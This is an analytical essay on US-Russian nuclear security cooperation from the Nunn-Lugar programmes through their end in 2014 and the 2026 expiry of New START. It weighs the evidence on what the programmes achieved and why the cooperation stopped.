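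The Defense Department received $300 million to $475 million for the programme in almost every year from 1992 to 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. Its total spending passed $10 billion within 25 years. The Energy and State Departments ran related programmes, and GAO counted $6.4 billion for all three departments up to 2003. Of this, $2.65 billion each went to destroying weapons and to securing weapons and materials, and $1.1 billion went to finding civilian work for arms factories and scientists.

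Most of the destruction listed in the table was of missiles, submarines and bombers that START I already required Russia and its neighbours to cut. According to the Defense Department's official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the United States offered help so that the new states could meet their treaty obligations. Much of the benefit was therefore that the cuts happened sooner. START II, signed in 1993, allowed the two countries to finish its cuts several years early if Washington helped to pay for Russia's. Aid may also have prevented some breaches of START I, since Russia could hardly afford the work.

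Scrapping missiles doesn't make warheads safer from thieves. A "deactivated" warhead has been removed from its missile but not necessarily dismantled, so someone still has to transport and guard it. American officials thought warheads were most vulnerable at the rail points where crews transferred them between trains and trucks. The 616 trainloads and 24 storage sites are therefore better indicators of the danger of theft than the much larger numbers above them.

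The Chemical Weapons Convention required Russia to destroy its stockpile, and GAO warned in 2003 that this could take 40 years or more. In the meantime, about $20 million of American fences, cameras and sensors helped protect two depots that held 35 percent of Russia's nerve agent, including the munitions small enough for a thief to carry. This was probably one of the programme's better investments.

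### Did it prevent a catastrophe?

Supporters point out that the Soviet collapse did not lead to the nuclear disaster many experts feared. Kassenova and Dalton (2011) write in *Celebrating 20 Years of Nunn-Lugar, With Questions About the Future* that the programme clearly deserves a significant share of the credit. Nunn and Lugar are more cautious in their foreword to Harahan's history, calling it "impossible to determine" which tragedies the programme may have averted.

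Seizures of smuggled material are the most direct evidence of leaks. RFE/RL (2001) reported that most trafficking incidents had not involved material that could be used in nuclear weapons. This may be because little such material leaked, or because the smugglers who had it were harder to catch. The number of seizures is also a poor guide to the programme's success, because the programme paid for detectors at borders, which lead to more seizures even if smuggling stays the same.

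By early 2003, eleven years after the programme began, the Defense Department had not installed a full security system at a single Russian warhead storage site. The Energy Department had installed improved systems for only 38 percent of Russia's weapons-usable nuclear material. Most of the stockpile had therefore depended on Russian protection for over a decade, and the feared disaster had not happened. This counts against the claim that only American aid prevented a catastrophe, and suggests that Russian guards coped better than Americans expected or that everyone was lucky.

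But a programme can be well worth having even if disaster was unlikely without it. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic theft was 2 percent a year without the programme and 1 percent with it (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one in 20 years would then fall from 33 percent to 18 percent, an enormous benefit for $10 billion. Yet 20 years without a catastrophic theft would be the more likely outcome in both cases, so the two decades that passed without one are very weak evidence that the programme worked.

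The programme's effect is easier to trace in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Kassenova and Dalton consider the removal of nuclear weapons from these countries its most important contribution, although they say the programme was not the only or even the main reason the three gave up their weapons. It paid for the dismantling, and the money was part of the bargain with Ukraine.

Better evaluation would have helped settle some of these questions. GAO found that auditors counted equipment without checking whether the projects achieved anything. On one visit in 2001, GAO staff watched them check about $270,000 worth of office equipment at a business centre. That year, GAO recommended that the department assess whether its projects were effective. By June 2005 it had completed 77 projects and had not formally reviewed any of them afterwards. Kassenova and Dalton add that pressure from Congress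 to show success led agencies to adopt measures that confused outputs with achievements.

### Did American aid pay for new Russian weapons?

Critics in Congress argued that the programme would free Russian money for modernising nuclear forces. This objection still applies when the US pays American contractors instead of giving Russia cash, because Russia saves whatever it would otherwise have spent on the work.

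The objection is most convincing for weapons that Russia had to scrap under a treaty, because without aid it would have had to pay for the work itself or break the treaty. It is much less convincing for security. The defence ministry left two thirds of the American fencing uninstalled because it couldn't afford the labour, so it would hardly have bought the fencing itself. Russia also could have saved at most about $290 million a year, since funding for projects there totalled $866.5 million for 1997 to 1999, according to Koch's figures.

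The heptyl affair gave the critics a better example, because American railcars and containers carried fuel that Russia then sold for commercial launches. Shortly before the Americans learned of the launches, Congress had passed a defence law for fiscal year 2002 that required the Defense Department to consider revenue from the programme's projects when it negotiated contracts with Russia.

Some officials worried that better security at working military bases would make Russian forces more effective. In January 2003, new US guidelines ruled out aid to most sites that handled warheads for deployed weapons. The Energy Department had already made basic improvements at 24 such Russian Navy sites, but at many of them it had to drop its plans for stronger protection against theft by insiders.

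## Laboratory links, uranium purchases and multilateral bodies

By the end of 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed, American weapons scientists had visited both of its nuclear weapons design centres, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, at Soviet invitation. The centres were in closed towns that appeared on no Soviet map. American officials, by contrast, were still asking to see Russian warhead storage sites in 2003.

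### How the weapons laboratories began working together

The contacts grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but didn't specify how to check, and each side accused the other of breaking it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They lowered a cable into a hole beside the device and calculated the explosion's power from the speed of the shock wave along the cable.

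*Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among American participants published in Los Alamos Science, reports that the two sides' measurements agreed well. Technical talks continued until 1990, partly because the scientists had to design devices that kept the cables from picking up secret information about the bomb. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets. He told an American colleague that being able to put faces to those cities made a big difference.

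Soviet scientists proposed joint research as early as 1988, but the Americans suspected the Soviets were only after intelligence. In December 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors how to keep Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for countries such as Iran and Iraq. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested going to Russia and asking the laboratory directors there. Within about ten weeks, the American and Russian directors had visited each other's laboratories.

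Watkins allowed joint work only in pure science. Under the first contracts, signed in October 1992, Los Alamos paid $100,000 to test a large Russian electrical generator powered by explosives and another $100,000 for five smaller ones that produced very strong magnetic fields. The money came from the laboratory's own research budget, and the Russians received it only when they delivered. Los Alamos did not track how they spent it, which avoided the arguments over tax and audits that slowed the Defense Department's programme. The price was also low, since copying one of these generators had cost the Americans almost $300,000 in the early 1980s.

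### What a security upgrade consisted of

The Energy Department's programme to secure fissile material was called material protection, control and accounting. Protection keeps outsiders away from the material, control limits what staff can do with it, and accounting establishes how much there should be and whether it is still there.

A protection system has to "detect, delay, and respond", in the words of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. It works if the guards can arrive before a thief who has set off an alarm gets away. A cheap sensor in the right place can therefore improve security more than a thicker door. Suppose a thief needs two minutes to get from the fence to the building, six to break into the vault and two to escape, and the guards need five to arrive. With a sensor on the fence, the guards arrive halfway through the break-in. If the only alarm goes off when the vault opens, they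 arrive three minutes after the thief has escaped.

Fence alarms don't stop employees from stealing nuclear material, because employees have passes. Catching them requires radiation detectors at the exits and an inventory based on measurement. The Soviet Union had enormous paper records, but nobody checked them against the material. The records were kept to show that plants were meeting production targets, and managers put surplus plutonium aside in case they fell short. By 1993 the Americans had concluded that staff at Russian sites didn't know exactly how much material they held.

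It took Hecker more than two years to get an admission that plutonium theft was a problem. In June 1994 he asked Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said first that it couldn't happen, then that a thief would face grave consequences, and finally, "It's a problem." The Soviet security system had relied heavily on fear of punishment, and that fear weakened as the state did.

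The same month, the two directors signed contracts for a demonstration system at Arzamas-16. About half the equipment was Russian and half American, and all of it was connected to central computers that raised an alarm if they detected an unauthorised change. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, a run-down chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman had guarded a building that held highly enriched uranium (HEU). Scientists had largely finished a new system there by the end of 1994.

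A 1999 assessment by the National Research Council, which Talmadge quotes in a study of the programme, found that the programme had made considerable progress on physical protection but little on the primitive accounting systems at almost all sites. It was therefore weakest against theft by insiders, the danger that had persuaded Russian scientists to take part.

### Why scientists got further than officials

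Officials had been trying to reach the same material since early 1992, with about $10 million from the first Nunn-Lugar budget. After nearly two years, they had an agreement to improve one production line at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The line handled low-enriched uranium, which posed almost no risk, while thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium elsewhere on the site got no new protection. The laboratories did their first projects on weapons-usable material within months, for less than $2 million.

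Talmadge (2005), in *Striking a Balance*, attributes the difference mainly to how the governments and the scientists negotiated. Three American departments had to agree on every official position, so the governments managed only about one significant exchange every few months. Each side also treated any change as a concession. The scientists worked out a detailed plan together before each group persuaded its own government. The scientists also brought the Russian security service into the planning early, which made it less likely to block the work later. Russian officials were reluctant to admit formally that their country couldn't look after its own plutonium.

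Trust among the scientists was probably not enough without political help. Mikhailov could approve projects largely on his own because the Russian state was so weak in 1992 and 1993. For over a year, Hecker had urged the Energy Department in Washington to work on Russian material, without much response. An embarrassing congressional hearing opened a small policy window in April 1994. Members of Congress criticised Charles Curtis, a new under secretary, over reported thefts of Soviet material, and Hecker met him the next day. Hecker had a plan that American and Russian scientists had drafted in January, and Curtis told him to go ahead.

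By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine Russian sites, and Talmadge rates all nine as moderately or highly significant for the material they held. The government programme had added 17 sites, mostly minor ones. This comparison is unfair to the government programme, because the Energy Department had given it mainly civilian sites and assigned the defence sites to the laboratories. The two efforts also overlapped. American and Russian specialists who planned the laboratories' work on fissile material had got to know each other on a government project, the storage facility later built at Mayak.

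Access was also limited. Russian law barred Americans from the most sensitive buildings, whoever they worked for. So that work could go ahead there without Americans entering, the scientists agreed in 1995 on "assurances": Russian certificates, technical reports, and photographs and videotape of the installed equipment. This arrangement was similar to the Defense Department's photo audits.

Funding rose from about $40 million in fiscal year 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997, and then progress slowed. By 2005, after 13 years and more than $1 billion, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union. Talmadge blames growing bureaucratic control in both capitals. She shows that some of the most sensitive sites came first, so the delay can't be explained by the hard sites being left until last.

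One of her examples is a report that the two governments decided in 1995 to write for their presidents. American officials insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plan for four warhead assembly plants before the Russian scientists had persuaded their own government to accept it. Moscow immediately rejected that part, and the scientists could not revive it until the winter of 1997–98. The governments never finished the report.

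Her explanation is plausible, but she relies heavily on interviews with people from the laboratories, who had reason to blame the bureaucrats. Joe Pilat, a Los Alamos policy specialist, told the round table that the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible for the early stalemate as the American one. A programme that spends $115 million a year also attracts more supervision than one that spends $2 million, so it is unclear whether the informal approach could have lasted as the work grew.

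Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, credits the cooperation with helping ensure that Russia lost very little nuclear material and no weapons. He founded the programme, so he is hardly neutral, but the security improvements are easier to document. A GAO review summarised by HSToday found modern fences, cameras and tracking equipment at Russian sites, though the two countries had not completed every planned upgrade when the work ended in late 2014.

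### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

A government needs expertise as well as fissile material to make a bomb, and by 1992 many former Soviet scientists with that expertise were going unpaid. That year the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid them for civilian research, project by project.

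The scientists at Arzamas-16 at first told Hecker that the centre was nearly worthless, and that they would rather discuss sensitive matters with the Americans than with a wider international group. Partnering with another nuclear superpower also raised their standing with their own government. They changed their minds about the centre once it began paying out substantial sums in 1994. By 1996 the two weapons design laboratories had between a quarter and a third of the centre's roughly $84 million in funding. The total eventually passed $850 million, for more than 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*.

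The best evidence on whether such grants worked is a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, by Ball and Gerber, reports that 21 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The figure was 12 percent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

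The survey can't prove this, because scientists who win Western grants may differ from the rest in other ways that make them less interested in Iran, such as having better contacts in Europe or better job prospects at home. It would be more informative to compare them with the 12 percent of respondents who had applied for a Western grant and been turned down, but the reported figure combines that group with people who never applied. Western grant holders were also less willing to leave than scientists with only Russian grants. This suggests that success in winning grants doesn't fully explain the difference, though other differences between the groups might.

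The atomic ministry also barred the researchers from its institutes, so the survey missed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The State Department funded the survey from its money for the science centre, the programme under evaluation. The survey measured what people said they would consider doing, which is very different from measuring what they would do.

Actual leaks are much harder to count. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. A former institute director wrote in his memoirs that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992, when he was desperate for work.

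Knowledge can also spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift towards training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet states. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A grant programme can reduce the number of desperate people, but not to zero, and the National Academies pointed out that one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs, who passed American bomb secrets to Moscow in the 1940s, could do serious damage.

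Hecker never thought the danger of scientists leaving for Iraq or Iran was large, because the ones he knew were patriots who had spent their lives in closed towns. If he was right, few would have left even without the centre. He thought the greater risk would come later, when scientists could help a foreign government from home over the Internet.

The United States spent more than $1.2 billion on all its programmes for weapons experts up to 2008. Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, credits them with paying salaries when some institutes might not otherwise have survived. But the help didn't reach everyone. By October 1996, staff at Chelyabinsk-70 had not been paid for five months. Their director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself that month and left a note expressing his shame.

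Few attempts to create permanent civilian jobs succeeded. Weiner mostly blames the American departments, which she says defined success to suit their own needs. The Energy Department, for instance, claimed that one of its programmes had helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO found that the department had relied on reports from the companies and institutes involved without checking them.

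### Removing uranium and buying it

Moving dangerous material out of a country is simpler than guarding it there for decades. In 1994 Kazakhstan had about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, enough for more than 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. It was left over from a Soviet project to make submarine fuel. The Kazakh government told the Americans about it and agreed to give it up. That autumn, in an operation called Project Sapphire, about thirty American specialists spent several weeks repacking the uranium in secret. Military aircraft then flew it to the United States, where it went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kazakhstan received money and aid in return.

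The monitoring trade-off hardly arose. Kazakhstan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that February and had no weapons programme to hide. Most of the secrets at the plant had belonged to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Once the uranium had left, nobody needed to return to check on it. Russia could not have accepted the same arrangement for its main stocks, because it intended to remain a nuclear power.

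In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy surplus uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. In February 1993 the two governments agreed that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium over 20 years and sell it as fuel for American power stations. The programme became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

A power reactor needs uranium with only about 4 or 5 percent uranium-235, so Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with uranium enriched to about 1.5 percent. Each kilogram of 90 percent material makes (90 − 1.5) / (4.4 − 1.5), or about 30 kg, of fuel at 4.4 percent. Anyone who wanted to turn the fuel back into bomb material would need an enrichment plant, so a thief would gain little by stealing it.

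Russia made the last delivery in late 2013, on schedule. The programme had eliminated an average of 25 tonnes of HEU a year, or about as much every nine days as Project Sapphire removed in total. For much of the programme, fuel from Russian warheads supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

The exchange outlasted disputes over Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia, probably because both sides profited from each shipment. Russia earned billions of dollars and American power companies got fuel. Customers paid most of the cost, so Congress didn't have to vote every year on whether to help a former enemy. Because the material arrived in small instalments, a government that broke the agreement would have lost all the remaining deliveries or payments, while the other side could not have lost much more than one shipment. American monitors had to check that the uranium came from weapons stock, but they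 needed access only to the processing plants. Russian monitors had matching rights in America.

The commercial arrangement caused problems. The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation, also enriched uranium itself, so Russian imports competed with its own production. After it became a private company in 1998, it also had to satisfy shareholders. A dispute over who would pay for the natural uranium component of the fuel nearly stopped the programme in the late 1990s. The deal ended up needing public money, and Congress provided $325 million to help settle the dispute.

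The agreement ended a few months before Russia seized Crimea, so nobody knows whether it would have survived the seizure. Russia had already declined to extend it, preferring to sell fuel on ordinary commercial terms.

### After September 2001

The attacks on New York and Washington in September 2001 made it easier to imagine terrorists using nuclear material, although these attacks involved none. Anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists that autumn extended the fear to biological weapons. Programmes that had dealt with the effects of the Soviet collapse became part of the fight against terrorism, which gave other countries a stronger reason to pay for them.

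In June 2002 the Group of Eight (G8), made up of seven rich democracies and Russia, launched the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. They started in Russia, with projects such as destroying chemical weapons and dismantling old nuclear submarines. Much of this work was already under way or planned, so the 2001 attacks mainly brought in more donors. Each donor had to negotiate its own terms with Moscow, and disputes over liability and access delayed the spending.

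The next shock was the discovery that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, ran a network that sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. For a decade, programmes to stop expertise from spreading had concentrated on poor scientists in the former Soviet Union. They didn't cover Pakistan, and the largest known leak came from a celebrated scientist there who had suppliers in several other countries.

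In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. States must also guard related materials and control their export. The Council can impose duties on all UN members, whereas a treaty would have bound only the countries that joined it. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were making law for everyone else.

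President George W. Bush had proposed a resolution at the United Nations in September 2003, before the ship was intercepted, so Khan's confession cannot have prompted it, though the confession probably made the proposal harder to oppose. Rivals could also agree to the resolution because it required little of them. It targets groups that no government wanted armed, and it involves no inspections. States report on their own laws to a committee that cannot punish them, and many have been slow to put the rules into practice.

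The Nuclear Security Summits began without a new disaster. In April 2009 President Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security and pledged an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders from 47 countries met in Washington a year later, and summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

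The summits produced voluntary promises rather than a treaty. They mainly gave officials a deadline, since a president attending a summit wants something to announce. Ukraine, for example, shipped out the last of its HEU in March 2012, days before the Seoul meeting. In May 2016, an amendment strengthening the main treaty on protecting nuclear material took effect, after waiting since 2005 for enough countries to ratify it. Some of this would have happened anyway, but probably later. The promises mostly concerned civilian material, although much of the world's HEU is in military stocks. Obama's four-year goal was also not met.

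### How the forms compare

The table includes the Defense Department's programme for comparison. "Depth" means how much a state had to reveal or give up.

| Form | Speed | Depth | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department programme | Slow: months or years of negotiation per project | High: foreign contractors and auditors at defence sites | $300–475 million in most years | Original agreement with Russia ended in 2013 |
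| Joint laboratory science | Fast: first contracts within a year of the Soviet collapse | Moderate: visits to secret towns, unclassified research | $200,000 for the first contracts | About two decades, dependent on political approval |
| Material protection and accounting | Fast at first, slower after 1997 | High, but no entry to the most sensitive buildings | Over $1 billion by 2005 | Ended in Russia in late 2014; equipment needs upkeep |
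| Science centre | Two years from agreement to first substantial funding | Low to moderate: scientists and projects disclosed | Over $850 million | Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave |
| Kazakhstan removal | Months | High, but only once | Tens of millions of dollars | Permanent |
| Uranium purchase | Two years to the first deliveries, then 20 years | Moderate: monitors at processing plants | Billions, mostly paid by fuel buyers | Completed on schedule; dilution is hard to reverse |
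| Global Partnership | Nine months after the 2001 attacks | Varied by project | Up to $20 billion pledged | Continues without Russia |
| Resolution 1540 | Seven months from proposal to adoption | Low: national laws and self-reporting | Little, apart from each state's own controls | Still in force |
| Nuclear Security Summits | One year from pledge to first meeting | Low: each state chose its promises | Mostly staff time, plus the cost of keeping promises | Four meetings, ending in 2016 |

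## Why nuclear security cooperation with Russia ended

The cooperation began to end before the conflict over Ukraine. In 2012 Russia refused to renew the umbrella agreement, which officials called "not consistent with our ideas" about future cooperation, according to Arms Control Today. For months, programme managers delayed or halted projects while the two governments talked. On 14 June 2013, three days before the agreement expired, the governments signed a narrower one.

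Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that Russia's defence ministry dropped out of the programme and that Russia would finish destroying its missiles and chemical weapons at its own expense. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, would keep working with the Americans to secure nuclear material. Russia could now take legal action over damage if 90 days of talks failed. The Americans had already made substantial improvements at warhead storage sites, but some of the training, testing and maintenance they had planned there never happened.

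Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and the United States responded partly by suspending cooperation on nuclear energy. That December, about 40 American and Russian officials met in Moscow and signed a three-page declaration ending most of the remaining work on New Year's Day, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. American-funded work stopped across Russia's whole weapons complex, at every plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, and at all but a few other sites with substantial amounts of weapons-usable material, according to the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. Also that December, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for securing material in Russia, according to *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (Reif, 2015).

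Russia attended the Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague in March 2014 but stayed away from the last one, in Washington in 2016. Russia's foreign ministry objected to what it called outside interference in the work of international organisations, according to the Hudson Institute's *Russia-US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes*. Russian analysts also said that the summits bypassed bodies where Russia had a leading role or a veto.

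The plutonium agreement took longer to end. The United States and Russia had signed it in 2000, and under a 2010 amendment each promised to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium (about 4,250 significant quantities) that it no longer needed for defence. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) attributes this largely to a dispute over how the United States would dispose of its share. The Americans had given up on turning the plutonium into reactor fuel, which was proving very expensive, and wanted to dilute and bury it instead. President Vladimir Putin objected that they could dig it up again.

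Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation on 27 October 2025. In his 2016 decree, he had also promised not to use the 34 tonnes in weapons, and that promise still stands.

### Weighing the causes

Russia no longer needed American money. Krepon argues in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P* that the programmes were possible only while Moscow was a "supplicant" and Washington was generous. In *Nuclear security in Russia*, Bunn and Kovchegin (2017) estimate from published procurement records that Rosatom's sites were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security contracts by the mid-2010s. American funding had become fairly small by comparison.

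This matches the earlier invented example, in which a state accepts intrusive inspection only while having no deal looks worse. As Russia recovered, it could more easily do without American help, but American visitors could still learn secrets. Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, told Horner and Collina that Russia had no doubt decided the "meager funds" weren't worth the intrusion at its most sensitive military sites. Western experts also told them that Moscow resented depending on Washington to secure its own weapons. Money, pride and secrecy are hard to separate here, because a richer government can more easily refuse aid for any of these reasons.

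Fading fear of nuclear theft doesn't fully explain why Russia stopped cooperating, because many Russian officials had never shared the American fear. In 2002 the head of security for Russia's nuclear complex said it was "absolutely impossible" for terrorists to build a bomb even if they had the material. Two years later the defence minister claimed that Russia had never lost any plutonium or uranium, although a thief had taken weapons-grade uranium from a plant at Podolsk, near Moscow, in 1992. Yet Putin agreed with President George W. Bush in 2005 that nuclear terrorism was among the gravest threats to both countries. Russia cooperated for two decades despite many officials' doubts, so those doubts alone can't explain why it stopped.

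Relations were already deteriorating before the conflict in Ukraine, which is the obvious explanation for the break in December 2014. In 2010 GAO called high-level Russian commitment to the work "questionable". In November 2013, months before the seizure of Crimea, Russia reportedly told the United States that it would reduce its participation the following year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia urges continued cooperation with USA*. The United States was also gradually handing responsibility to Russia and expected to end its assistance by January 2018. The conflict therefore probably cut the assistance short by about three years. It also made it much harder to replace the aid with a partnership of equals that could have continued after 2018.

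American decisions contributed too. Washington suspended nuclear energy work, and in May 2014 it also stopped planning for joint research under an agreement signed only eight months earlier, according to Interfax's *Russia’s Rosatom ready to continue nuclear safety cooperation with US*. Rosatom blamed these suspensions for the breakdown. It had an interest in doing so, but its complaint has some merit, because the United States had cut the work in which it treated Russia as a scientific equal while hoping to keep the work in which it treated Russia as a recipient of aid. Russia has since refused to discuss nuclear security unless the talks also cover energy, safety and science, and the Americans have rejected that condition.

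Congress then made it difficult to resume the work. From fiscal year 2015, it largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new projects in Russia. At first, the energy secretary could waive the ban in the interest of national security. From fiscal year 2017, a waiver required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the secretaries of defence and state. By 2020, no energy secretary had issued a waiver. GAO could not tell whether lifting the ban would help, because the Russian government refused its requests for interviews.

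Russia's recovery and its dislike of foreign visitors best explain why the work was shrinking by 2013. The crisis over Ukraine best explains why most of what remained ended so suddenly. The American cuts came too late to have started the decline.

### What outlived the politics

By the time the work ended, the two countries had improved security in about 210 buildings that held nuclear material and at 97 warhead storage areas. The Deep Cuts Commission's *US-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* found that the countries had completed almost all the major installations they had planned. But at one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors, and the Americans never learned whether Russia completed them. At another, Russia dropped a $1 million plan to move the guards' building so that the guards could respond faster.

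Equipment wears out, and some of the cameras from the 1990s were obsolete by 2014. So American teams also rated 25 sites on how well they could maintain their own systems, for example by training staff and testing alarms. Between 2010 and the last round of ratings, most of which were done from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half, though many sites still had low scores.

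Bunn and Kovchegin think the two sides never agreed on what they were trying to sustain. Most Russians took "sustainability" to mean repairing equipment and stocking spare parts, with American money where possible. The Americans wanted sites to stay hard to rob, which also depends on management, testing and alert staff, so a site with careless guards could still meet the Russian standard.

The programme's most lasting effect may have been on Russian law. Americans and Russians had worked together on many of Rosatom's security rules. Government regulations also require nuclear sites to pay up to 2 percent of their income into a reserve fund, which their parent agency can use for expensive improvements at any of them. In 2015, after the break, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator began requiring sites to evaluate their security using data from real tests rather than manufacturers' specifications.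 American experts kept advising the regulator and helped with 11 regulations in all. But the regulator has limited power over Rosatom, and inspectors have sometimes overlooked violations that a site couldn't afford to fix.

Training continued after American funding ended. Russia now requires it for particular security jobs and has university courses in nuclear security, but some programmes that the Americans had helped set up were struggling by 2017. Local leadership also mattered. The Podolsk plant where the 1992 theft took place became a model site, largely because its managers made security a priority.

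Joint work in other countries survived the 2014 break. For years, the United States and Russia had been returning Russian-supplied uranium fuel to Russia from research reactors abroad. In late 2013 they extended the programme to 2024, and by early 2015 Russia had received 2,136 kg of highly enriched fuel.

### What is known about Russian security now

Outsiders know very little about how well Russia protects its nuclear material today. When GAO reviewed the question in 2020, most of the latest direct American assessments of individual sites dated from 2014 or earlier. GAO asked the CIA for information about threats to the material but did not receive it. GAO's public findings on those threats rely on six experts from outside government.

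Those experts thought Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outside attackers but were probably not doing enough to prevent theft by employees. Bunn and Kovchegin report, for example, that American specialists had seen security gratings on some windows that an employee could open from inside without setting off an alarm. The specialists had also seen that Russian rules required two people to enter sensitive areas together but didn't require them to stay within sight of each other once inside.

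Russian practice was better than American practice in some ways. Special forces sometimes played intruders without warning the guards, and in one test they broke into a weapons assembly plant at Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16). The security services have also tightened control over the closed towns, which may have reduced the risk of insider theft for now. One expert told GAO that sites might come to rely too heavily on guards and neglect accounting for nuclear material.

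Bunn and Kovchegin set out four possible futures: continuous improvement, no change, slow erosion and collapse. They called the outcome "highly uncertain" and did not predict which would happen. Their study and GAO's review predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The war could have taken money and guards away from nuclear sites, or led Russia to guard them more closely. The available evidence isn't enough to tell which effect was larger.

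### The expiry of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchange because of American support for Ukraine. The limits remained in place without much of the checking until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep to New START's deployment limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump rejected the offer on the day the treaty expired and called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Neither side published such a deal, and it would have run out in August. In late September,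 Putin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

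The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission was a small sign of movement, but it did not commit China to anything. By early December 2026, no binding limit had replaced New START.

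It is unclear whether any American and Russian specialists still work together on guarding nuclear material. In 2020 they still had a few small exchanges, including those with the civilian regulator. The funding ban allowed these because the Energy Department counted them as an exchange of ideas with shared costs. The exchanges may have ended after the 2022 invasion. The Shenzhen dialogue could eventually cover nuclear material security, but the leaders announced no plans to include it.

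### Which features made cooperation last

Most of the work that ended first took Americans to the most secret places.

| Joint work | What Americans could see in Russia | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, securing warheads | Military sites | Ended in June 2013 |
| Securing material at Rosatom's main sites | Parts of the weapons complex | Ended at the close of 2014 |
| Converting research reactors to safer fuel | Mostly civilian reactors | Russia ended the agreement in October 2016, after one of six planned conversions |
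| Drafting security regulations | Very little | Still active around 2019 |
| Returning uranium from other countries | Very little | Continued after 2014 |

The monitoring trade-off partly explains this order. Converting a research reactor reveals few military secrets, yet Russia ended the agreement on conversion during a wider quarrel. Returning uranium also gave Russia a respected role as a supplier taking back its own fuel, so secrecy may not be the main reason that work lasted.

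Many advocates of renewed cooperation want a partnership of equals in place of aid. Equal terms would remove one source of Russian resentment, but they did not save the other agreements. The plutonium agreement set the same target for both countries, and New START gave them the same limits and inspection rights. The 2013 research agreement was designed for joint projects, but Washington stopped planning work under it within a year. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that arms control has declined more widely partly because leaders are punished in domestic politics for compromising with a rival. Equal terms do little to protect an agreement from that domestic opposition.

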